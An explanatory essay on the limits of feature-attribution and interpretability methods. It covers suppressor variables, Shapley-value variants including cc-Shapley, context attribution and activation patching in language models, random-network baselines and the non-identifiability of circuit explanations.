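Both features have mean 0, so when only one is known, the marginal value is simply that feature's own value. Under the conditional rule, a reading of −1 is on average half due to cold and half due to error, so the expected temperature is −0.5. An error of 1 is no evidence about the temperature, so that value stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

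- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(−1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −1 and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 + 1) = 1.
- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(−0.5 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.25 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 + 0.5) = 0.25.

Both rules therefore give X₂ a score as large as X₁'s, but in the opposite direction. A reader who took the scores as information about the weather would conclude that large thermometer errors tend to occur on warm days.

### The statistical association property

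Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and his co-workers call this the statistical association property. A method has it if

score of Xⱼ is not zero ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

where "not zero" allows for sampling error. The requirement works in one direction only. An associated feature may still score zero, and a method that gave every feature zero would pass. Haufe and colleagues accordingly describe the property as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

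They list the methods that analyses of simple examples have shown to violate it:

- LIME, Integrated Gradients, and SHAP with either marginal or conditional expectations.
- Gradients, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each feature.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.
- Permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature.
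- Counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the inputs that would change the prediction.
- Pixel flipping, which removes features and records how much worse the predictions get. Researchers also use it to test other methods' faithfulness, so such tests reward methods that highlight suppressors.

For Shapley values, they add, the violation may depend on the value function.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for several of these methods in a problem with two classes and two features. Only the first feature differs between the classes, but the noise in the two features has a correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the second feature, the suppressor, −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With noise variances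 of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. Because this is the best classifier, more data would not remove the suppressor's weight. Reading the coefficients of a simple linear model therefore does not avoid the problem.

### Why the property might be necessary

Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of importance scores all require the property.

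People check a model by comparing the highlighted features with what an expert expects. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject an accurate model because age has a high score. People also use scores to discover associations, and a high score for a suppressor would lead a laboratory to investigate a feature that has no association with Y. Finally, they use scores to decide what to change. Changing a suppressor may change the prediction but not Y, so advice to change it would be useless to anyone who cares about the outcome.

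The first point is more serious when the variable is a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose X₂ stands for sex, in standardised units, and X₁ is a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. The full model's prediction equals Y, so it is statistically independent of sex. An auditor who saw the high score for sex might demand that the developers remove sex from the inputs. The refitted model would predict X₁/2, which has a correlation of −0.71 with X₂, so removing sex would make the predictions depend on it.

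Haufe and colleagues think examples like this cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. If the thermometer's error grows by 1, its reading drops by 1 and the prediction doesn't change.

### The case for giving the suppressor a score

Still, f contains x₂. If somebody enters an error of 2 instead of 1 and leaves the reading unchanged, the prediction rises by one degree. If a score is meant to describe the model, it should therefore not be zero for x₂. Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal values leads to the same answer, since it concerns what happens to the output when somebody sets an input. Wilming and colleagues recognise this as a separate meaning of importance, "influence on the model decision", and both features are important in this sense in their own version of the example.

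The model's dependence on X₂ has practical consequences. If a database fault pairs each reading with the error from some other day, the model's expected squared error rises from 0 to 2, twice that of always predicting the average temperature. If somebody repairs the thermometer but leaves the old corrections in the file, the expected squared error is 1. An engineer who had been told that X₂ was unimportant would not think to check it. And if the prediction determines an important decision, anyone who can alter the record of X₂ can alter that decision.

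The property also depends only on the data. Whether Xⱼ is associated with Y has nothing to do with f, so the list of features that may receive a score is the same for a good model and a bad one. Consider a model fitted to too few cases, which has picked up a third feature that is pure noise:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃

Here X₃ is independent of everything else, and using it is a mistake that a developer debugging the model needs to find. But because X₃ is independent of Y, a method with the statistical association property must give it a score of zero.

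This is a serious problem for the claim that debugging requires the property. The expert checks a model by looking for highlighted features that should not be there. If the method can never highlight a feature unrelated to the outcome, a model that relies on such a feature will always pass. The check would still catch features that are associated with the outcome for a bad reason, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data, but these are only some of the features a model can wrongly rely on.

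### Which uses survive

For debugging, then, a score about the model is the right starting point, though it can't finish the job. It shows that the model depends on x₂ and on x₃, but not that one of these is useful and the other is an error. Two of the population quantities from earlier separate them:

| Feature | Change in output per unit | Variance explained alone | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, the reading | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
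| x₂, the error | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃, noise | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Like each of the two coins, the suppressor explains nothing on its own but has a positive LOCO score. If a feature scores zero on both measures, the model would be better off without it. Estimating these scores does not require a causal graph.

Haufe and colleagues partly accept this division of labour. They describe a regulator worried about a protected attribute, a physician worried about confounded features and a developer who wants to delete unused inputs, and say no single explanation can serve all three. The developer needs a list of the features the model uses, including suppressors. This fits poorly with their claim that the property is necessary for checking models in general.

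The argument about discovery is stronger. Someone who wants to know which features are associated with the outcome will be misled by a score for X₂, and the property prevents this mistake. But it also prevents some discoveries. Haufe and colleagues' own example of a promising use is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between several unknown genes. If two genes worked like the two fair coins, neither would be associated with the disease, so a method with the property would have to score both at zero, even though together they determine who falls ill. Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, since if one coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the other would be associated with Y. But genes close to that balance would still have associations too weak to find in a small sample.

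Some researchers would also want to find a suppressor. For example, a hospital that wants a more accurate test should record the patient's age if that removes half of the remaining error, even if age is unrelated to the disease.

The property helps least with choosing interventions. Income was associated with default in the job-security example, so it could receive a score, yet raising it prevented no defaults. A feature can also affect the outcome without being associated with it. Picture a house where X₂ is the warmth outside, X₁ is the heating and Y is the temperature indoors, all measured from their averages. The house obeys

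X₁ = −X₂ + noise and Y = X₁ + X₂

because an imperfect thermostat turns the heating down as the weather gets warmer. The indoor temperature equals the noise, so it is independent of the weather. But warmer weather would heat the house if the heating stayed the same, and someone deciding how to set the heating by hand needs to know that. With the same normal distributions, the house produces exactly the same data as the thermometer, where X₂ has no effect on Y at all. No test of association can tell the two apart.

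### Relating one feature at a time

The simplest way to satisfy the property is to look at each feature separately. Haufe and co-workers introduced such a method, called Pattern, for linear models in 2014. It scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output:

score of Xⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X))

In the thermometer example, Cov(X₁, X₁ + X₂) = 2 − 1 = 1 and Cov(X₂, X₁ + X₂) = −1 + 1 = 0. The suppressor, X₂, therefore gets zero importance, even though it has the same coefficient in f as the reading, X₁.

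Haufe and colleagues say that Pattern and its successors have the property under well-defined conditions. Whether they have it depends partly on how good the model is. Suppose a developer leaves the error out and predicts X₁/2. The Pattern scores are then 1 and −0.5, so X₂ scores zero in the model that uses it and −0.5 in the model that doesn't. Both scores correctly describe how the predictions vary with X₂ across days, which is the kind of information the auditor concerned about sex needed, but they don't show which inputs the model uses.

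PatternGAM extends the idea to generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. PatternLocal extends it to explanations that approximate a complicated model with a linear one near a single case. Haufe and colleagues report that these extensions did better than earlier methods on benchmarks with nonlinear data. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes all three methods as refitting the outcome to one feature at a time, and objects that this loses information that appears only when features are combined. In the two-coin example, each coin has zero covariance with Y, so such a method would assign no importance to either coin.

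### Intervening on the context

cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", is Martin and Haufe's attempt to keep the combinations without crediting suppressors. They separate the feature under study, Xⱼ, from the other known features S, which they call its context. The analyst conditions on the feature under study but intervenes on the context. What the feature adds to S is then

E[Y | Xⱼ = xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

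and the cc-Shapley value is the average of these contributions with the usual Shapley weights.

On the day (−1, 1), the thermometer reading contributes −0.5 with no context. With the error as context, it contributes 0, because the average temperature and the temperature implied by the two numbers are both 0. The reading's score is ½(−0.5) + ½(0) = −0.25. The error contributes 0 with no context. With the reading as context, somebody sets the display to −1, so the display is no longer evidence about the weather and learning the error changes nothing. The error's score is therefore 0.

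The scores (−0.25, 0) add up to −0.25, but the prediction and the average are both 0. Efficiency fails because the formula treats a feature differently when it is being scored than when it is context, so the scores don't come from a single value function v(S). Martin and Haufe accept this because the unequal treatment removes the suppressor. But users can no longer read the scores as a division of the prediction, which was a main attraction of Shapley values.

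The other causal variants behave differently here. The table adds a second day, (1, 1), when the prediction is 2.

| Scores for (x₁, x₂) | Day (−1, 1), prediction 0 | Day (1, 1), prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Conditional | (−0.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.75) |
| Causal Shapley | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Asymmetric Shapley | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| do-Shapley | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
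| cc-Shapley | (−0.25, 0) | (1.25, 0) |

Causal Shapley values credit the error because they explain the model, and both inputs affect its output. The do-Shapley values are zero because changing a thermometer does not change the weather.

Asymmetric Shapley values give the suppressor zero and still add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe object that they can also give zero to a feature associated with the outcome when an intermediate step separates the two. Suppose diabetes raises blood glucose and high glucose causes thirst. Thirsty patients are more likely to have diabetes, but thirst adds no information once glucose is known. Because the causal order puts glucose first, thirst scores zero. If the causation ran the other way, from thirst through glucose to diabetes, thirst would come first and get a score. cc-Shapley always includes the term with no other features as context, so thirst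 gets some credit in both cases.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe's main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15 per cent do. C has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise has standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

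Ordinary Shapley values built on conditional expectations give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. For a patient with a glucose of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 18 per cent based on that reading alone. It rises to 99 per cent if the breakfast was small (C = 20), because so little food can't account for the glucose, and falls below 0.1 per cent if the breakfast was large (C = 100). The large breakfast therefore scores about −9 percentage points and the glucose about −6, which together make up the drop from 15 per cent to nearly zero. The cc-Shapley values are 0 for the breakfast and still −6 for the glucose. Information about the breakfast still affects the glucose score, because the size of the breakfast changes what a glucose reading implies about diabetes.

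A doctor who has seen a patient's glucose reading should think diabetes less likely after learning that the patient ate a big breakfast, and −9 is a fair summary of how much less likely. Martin and Haufe call this negative association spurious and the idea that one big breakfast makes diabetes less likely absurd. The idea is absurd as a claim about causes, but the ordinary score is wrong only if a reader takes it to mean that eating a big breakfast helps prevent diabetes.

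In a second invented example, the ordinary Shapley value has the wrong sign for a real risk factor. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both the index and the disease raise two measures of blood sugar. The index's Shapley value is negative overall because a high index partly explains high blood sugar, so a heavy patient's high blood sugar is weaker evidence of diabetes. The index's cc-Shapley value is positive and equals its score when studied alone.

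### Simulated models and proteins

Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. In every model, they predicted the outcome from X₁ alone, with X₂ observed, and with X₂ set by intervention, and compared the coefficients of X₁. When X₂ acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value for X₁ alone, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged.

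The second result follows from the theory if the causal graph is right. The experiment goes further because the analysts learned the graph from the data, using a version of LiNGAM called DirectLiNGAM, rather than supplying it themselves. However, the simulations met all the conditions that LiNGAM needs.

Martin and Haufe used real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph they treated as known. They sorted each concentration into three levels and predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. When PKC was considered alone, a high level of it was associated with slightly more PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Many high values of P38 also received negative Shapley values. For Jnk, all the methods broadly agreed.

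Both PKC and P38 are connected to PKA through colliders in the graph, so collider bias plausibly explains the difference. But nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, and agreement with the one-feature analysis can't be used to judge the scores because Martin and Haufe reject that analysis as incomplete.

### What the graph has to supply

cc-Shapley satisfies the statistical association property only with a qualification. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if the graph contains no open path between it and the outcome. This gives the property whenever the graph is "faithful", meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing or blocked path. The two coins break that condition, because both cause Y and yet each is independent of it. Their cc-Shapley values are ¼ or −¼. That seems the right answer, and it violates the property as Haufe and colleagues state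 it.

The word "causal" in the method's name refers only to the context. The feature being scored keeps all its associations with the outcome, including those due to a common cause. In the job-security example, with income and job security both recorded, a high income contributes 9 − 15 = −6 points with no context and 0 once an intervention has set job security. Its cc-Shapley value is the average, −3 points, even though raising income would prevent no defaults. The method therefore removes suppressors without identifying which features are worth changing.

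cc-Shapley also needs a correct causal graph. The thermometer and the house produce identical data, but their different graphs lead to different cc-Shapley values for X₂. In the house, setting the heating to −1 makes the expected indoor temperature −1, and learning that the warmth outside is 1 raises it to 0. The value is therefore 0.5 for the house, compared with 0 for the thermometer. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge, and that their assumption of no hidden common causes is typically an oversimplification. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires two fitted models for each feature in each context.

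Learning the graph from data may sometimes help. In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, Roos et al. (2026) estimate causal Shapley values from a set of graphs that cannot be told apart using the data. In most of their settings, these estimates were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values were, even when the learned set of graphs was wrong. They did not study cc-Shapley, so it is unclear whether it tolerates such errors equally well.

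## What do interventions inside a neural network establish?

The thermometer and the house produce the same data, so an analyst needs outside knowledge to determine which causal graph is right. A neural network doesn't pose this problem, because its code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) specify every step from input to output. An analyst can set any intermediate value, let the rest of the calculation run as usual, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run on the same input. No hidden common cause can link the value she sets to the output, so any difference between the outputs is the effect of her change.

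Intervening inside a neural network establishes how much a particular change matters for a particular input. It doesn't establish what value the analyst should change a component to, or whether the components she changed are "the mechanism" behind the network's behaviour.

### Removing a passage from a prompt

A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Users often put documents into the prompt, and context attribution scores each passage by its contribution to the response. The simplest score comes from leaving a passage out:

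score of passage j = log P(response | all passages) − log P(response | all passages except j)

ContextCite, a method from 2024, instead removes many random sets of passages and fits a linear model that predicts the response's probability, on a log-odds scale, from which passages are present. As in LIME, the coefficients are the scores. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, with 64 removals per conversation. When there are fewer measurements than coefficients, many sets of scores fit equally well, even though every measured effect is exact, and ContextCite chooses among them by favoring sets with few non-zero scores.

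Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods on information that a model could get from either its context or its training. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages. Three passages came from documents on which they also trained the model further, and three came from documents left out of that training. They then compared the scores before and after the training.

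The three methods that rely on the response's probability, including ContextCite, gave lower scores after the training. The fourth, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal states, and its scores changed only slightly. For all four methods, the passage rankings before and after the training agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks.

Suppose that before training, the probability of the right answer is 90 per cent with a passage in the prompt and 20 per cent without it. The passage scores log(0.9/0.2) = 1.5. If the model then learns the same fact in training, the probability without the passage might rise to 88 per cent, lowering the score to 0.02. Trinh and colleagues regard such a drop as unfaithful, since the passage supports the answer as well as it did before. But training has changed the model, and 0.02 correctly measures the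 effect of removing the passage from the new model's prompt. LOCO similarly gives a low score to one of two duplicate features, because the other supplies the same information. It would be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant when somebody needs it to verify the answer. A person can check whether the passage supports the answer by reading both.

Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether each passage came from the training documents. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This shows that the scores don't indicate where a passage came from. The result is weaker evidence about which source the model used, because a model can use a passage in its prompt even if it could have answered without it.

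### What takes the word's place

Deleting single words often leaves broken text, which is another case of the problem of unrealistic combinations. For example, LIME might turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad" (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *LIME-LLM*). Their method has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. They tell it to keep the classifier's original label for half of the altered sentences, and to push the classifier towards a different one for the other half.

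The two instructions can give different effects for the same word. Suppose a classifier gives "The movie was bad" a 95 per cent probability of being negative. Replacing "bad" with "poor" might lower the probability to 93 per cent, replacing it with "great" to 3 per cent, and deleting it to 55 per cent. The effect of "bad" is then 2, 92 or 40 percentage points. Each figure correctly measures the effect of a different change, so a word's score means little unless the analyst states which change was made.

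On 150 sentences from three datasets, LIME-LLM matched the words that human annotators had marked better than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did. Its margin over Integrated Gradients was small for film reviews, at 0.681 against 0.665 on a scale where random scores get 0.5. But agreement with annotators isn't evidence of what the classifier used. LIME-LLM also masks strong sentiment words, which annotators are likely to mark, more often than other words when it tries to change the label.

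Another option is to average over replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could stand in that position, weighting each token by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict from left to right, so the weights need Bayes' rule to account for the words that follow. The result is a conditional value function for text.

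A model might complete the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 90 per cent. If the rest of the prompt makes "France" 10 per cent likely and no other word in its place would lead to "Paris", the denominator is 9 per cent and "France" scores log(90/9) = 2.3. If the rest of the prompt makes "of" 99 per cent likely, the denominator for "of" is at least 99 per cent of the numerator, so "of" can't score above about 0.01, even if changing it would ruin the response. The score measures the information that a token adds to the rest of the prompt, and predictable tokens add almost none. Shilpika and colleagues say that the score describes the distribution of texts, not the model's decision process. They tried it on eight models, but with only seven prompts.

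The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusions. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared token-scoring methods by removing high-scoring tokens, either by setting their internal representations to zero or by substituting padding, a filler token. With both replacements, its own methods had the best or joint best average in every comparison. But zeros and padding are both meaningless fillers, so we can't infer much from this result about replacing one word with another.

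### Copying an activation from one run to another

An analyst can also intervene after the network has read the prompt. The intermediate numbers that a network computes are its activations, and activation patching tests them in three steps:

1. Run the network on one prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and save an activation.
2. Run it on a second prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", but overwrite the same activation with the saved value. Everything computed later uses the new value.
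3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the second prompt.

If A is the activation, a′ the saved value and m(f(X)) the feature of the output that the analyst measures, such as the probability of "Paris", the target quantity is

effect = E[ m(f(X)) | do(A = a′) ] − E[ m(f(X)) ]

where the average runs over a set of prompts. For a single prompt, two runs of the network give the exact effect.

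An intervention's effect can be measured exactly and still mislead. Suppose component A normally raises the network's score for "Paris" by 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Component B is a backup that contributes nothing while A is active but adds 3 on this prompt if A is turned off. On the Colosseum prompt, both contribute 0.

| Intervention on the Eiffel Tower prompt | A | B | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
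| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time gives effects of −1 for A and 0 for B, although together they are responsible for the whole score. The −1 correctly predicts what would happen if A failed, but it understates A's contribution in an ordinary run, where A supplies all 4 points. To measure that contribution, the analyst has to patch A while holding B at its normal value of 0, so that B can't compensate. Researchers have found this kind of compensation in real language models and call it the hydra effect.

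A recent experiment shows what careful patching can establish. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer factual questions with a document in the prompt, then asked the models whether each answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of internal results for the earlier text. Changing or removing the document's part of the cache never altered the model's reply about the answer's source. The researchers then copied the part for the question and answer from one run into another with exactly the same question and answer wording. Every reply they could test switched to match the run they had copied from.

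In their two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also found directions in the cached numbers along which a push reversed at least 98.9 per cent of the replies, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. Copying only the components along these directions nearly reproduced the effect of the full transplant, and holding those components fixed nearly prevented it. Doing both tests is much better than showing only that a change can alter the output. The results are good evidence that the replies depend on something stored while the model was answering. They don't establish that the replies are true, since a model could store a wrong record of its source and repeat it faithfully.

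### From an effect to a mechanism

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's ladder to sort researchers' claims about the insides of networks. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

- Association: certain activations predict refusal. This supports the claim that an outside observer can read refusal from the activations, but not that the network uses them.
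- Intervention: setting the activations to another value changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the tested prompts, but not that these activations are the only route to refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
- Counterfactual: on a particular harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change to the activations would have made it refuse.

They also list the quantity each family of methods estimates and what people usually hope to learn from it. One family uses probes, which are simple classifiers that an analyst trains to read a concept, such as sentiment, from the activations. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.

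| Method | What it estimates | What people want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How the output varies near one input, or relative to a chosen baseline | Which features are responsible for the output |
| Probing | Whether a classifier can read a concept from the activations | Whether the network represents the concept |
| Activation patching | The effect of replacing an internal state | Which components alone produce the behaviour |
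| Sparse autoencoders | Features that reconstruct the activations well | What the network's basic concepts are |

A final group of methods comes with theorems that state which alternatives the method can't tell apart, and under what assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues' classification of feature attribution is debatable. They class all such scores as associational because nobody intervenes on the process that generated the data. That is fair for claims about the world, but SHAP and LIME do intervene on the model's inputs, and the same paper elsewhere counts changing a prompt as an intervention.

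Joshi and colleagues also argue that patching rarely supports counterfactual claims, because these require a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. This seems too strict for single activations. The network's own code is a structural model, and an analyst can fix the prompt and any random numbers, then rerun the same case with one activation changed. She must decide whether to hold the backup component fixed, but she can try it both ways. Claims about concepts are harder to test. "It would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify which activations to change, and different ways of translating the claim into activations may give different answers.

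A common error is to claim more than the evidence supports. For example, a paper may use patching to show that replacing a component changes the output, then call that component "the circuit" for a task in its abstract. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5 per cent could suggest more than the method supported. For 23 claims the gap was two levels, typically because the paper described a probe's success as showing that a model "encodes" a concept.

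This figure is rough. A language model did the main labelling, and when seven models labelled the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The figure also depends on reading "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers may mean only that a probe can find the concept. If we excuse the 12 claims that rest only on such conventions, the share falls to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand the papers, not whether the findings were wrong.

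### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions in its brain. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks, with a test that runs an explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checks whether the method still returns an explanation.

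The first demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some summaries of its activations were significantly correlated, at the usual 5 per cent level, with whether a review was positive. These correlations would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. A probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and that result is harder to dismiss.

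The paper therefore replaces guessing with a stricter comparison. It measures a probe's accuracy on the trained network and on B copies with fresh random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but they did not differ significantly at any layer from probes on 100 random copies of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In a third test, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The representations of the place names explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location before the first layer, and about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random layers.

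The likely reason is that random layers scramble the information about a sentence's words without destroying it. A probe can learn that traces of "superb" go with positive reviews whether or not the network was ever trained. The probe's accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment. The test also doesn't prove that BERT doesn't compute sentiment, because there may be a difference that the test failed to detect.

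These experiments concern probes, so they don't directly show that patching fails in the same way. Patching a random network does change its output, but random networks can still cast doubt on an analyst's interpretation of those changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching networks to causal models can, in general, find a match in random networks.

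### Several explanations for one network

The paper's deeper worry is non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst specifies a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation she will accept, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

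L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, answer implied by e) ]

averaged over the questions q. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore.

This can fail even in a tiny network that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit is a set of components that accounts for the network's behaviour. The usual test of a proposed circuit sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass with no error for both values of X, so collecting more inputs doesn't help to choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

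Different interventions can distinguish these circuits. When X is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if {B} were the whole circuit. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding tests can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that fit every result. This example is easy because both pathways are visible. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only for some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

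Researchers should report every explanation that their evidence does not rule out, along with the remaining error, the uncertainty from limited data, and a comparison with a suitable random network. The comparison can take little compute, since with only 20 random copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 per cent.

One objection is that a network carries out one definite computation, so at most one account of it can be true. The paper answers that anyone who believes this still needs evidence to identify the true account. Nobody disputes that there is one complete calculation, but the competing circuits are simplified summaries of it, and a summary can be accurate for some questions and wrong for others. Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. This helps when one candidate is simpler, but A and B are interchangeable, so neither is simpler by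 any reasonable standard.

A stronger objection, from pragmatists, is that an explanation only has to be useful. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on the next unless the evidence has ruled out explanations that would fail there. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody rephrases the question. In the small network, the circuit {A} is a useful explanation for an engineer who wants to delete B and keep the behaviour, but an engineer who deletes A to stop the behaviour, because a paper called it the mechanism, will see no change.

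## What can a score tell you about how the model will behave?

People often use importance scores to predict how a model will respond to a changed input. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income on the form would lower her predicted risk, and a hospital may want to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about the model, not the world. A score can still suggest the wrong answer, even if it measures a well-defined quantity and the software has computed it exactly.

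When a model has only one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both assign that feature the whole difference in output, f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score | Slope at the input | Output if the input rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | rises from 1 to 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | falls from 1 to 0.88 |
| x − x² | 0 | −1 | falls from 0 to −0.11 |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite directions. The third has a score of zero because its rise and fall cancel, yet its output would change as much as the others' in response to a very small step. All three scores correctly compare the input with the baseline, but they don't show how the model behaves between those two points or beyond them.

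### Reading a direction from a score

The sign of a score can mislead even when the model is linear. In the loan model, 30 − 0.2 × income − 0.5 × savings, the marginal score of income is −0.2 × (income − average income). If the average is 30, an applicant with an income of 20 gets a score of +2, because her low income raises her predicted risk. She would be wrong to conclude that a higher income would raise her predicted risk further. Dividing the score by −10, the difference between her income and the average, gives the slope of −0.2, but only because the model is linear.

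*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a critique of how business researchers use these tools, distinguishes two readings that are easy to confuse. A positive LIME coefficient means that increasing the feature raises the approximate model's prediction near the case, whereas a positive SHAP score means that the feature's current value contributes positively to the prediction.

Some important features have no overall direction. *φ-Table* (2025) tested this with an invented formula that included two linear features, a symmetric curve and a pair of interacting features. It ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score, then fitted a linear model to the highest-ranked ones to look for directions. Over 100 repetitions, this method recovered the signs of the truly linear features without error, but many features with high SHAP scores showed no clear direction.

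Plotting the scores of many cases doesn't always help. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which SHAP scores for age rise with patients' ages, while the prediction for one of those patients falls if only her age increases. A small model shows how this can happen. Let

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂

where the features are independent and have mean 0. The marginal Shapley values are φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and φ₂ = x₁x₂/2. For a patient with x₂ = −1.5, the score of x₁ is 0.25x₁, which rises with x₁, but the prediction is −0.5x₁, which falls. Half of the interaction is in the other feature's score, which drops by 0.75 for every unit of x₁.

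The paper proposes checking how much a feature's SHAP score varies among nearby cases when that feature is held fixed. If each score depends only on its own feature, changing the feature changes its score and the prediction by the same amount. The plot then shows how the prediction changes with the feature, which is how most people would want to read it.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that examples like 3x − 2x² are not isolated oddities. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

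- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over the baseline distribution. This is the efficiency axiom for a model's prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. Conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated, since it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

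The theorem also requires that, for any behaviour the user might want to detect near the input, the model class includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU neural networks, which are piecewise linear, meet this condition at a modest size. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough.

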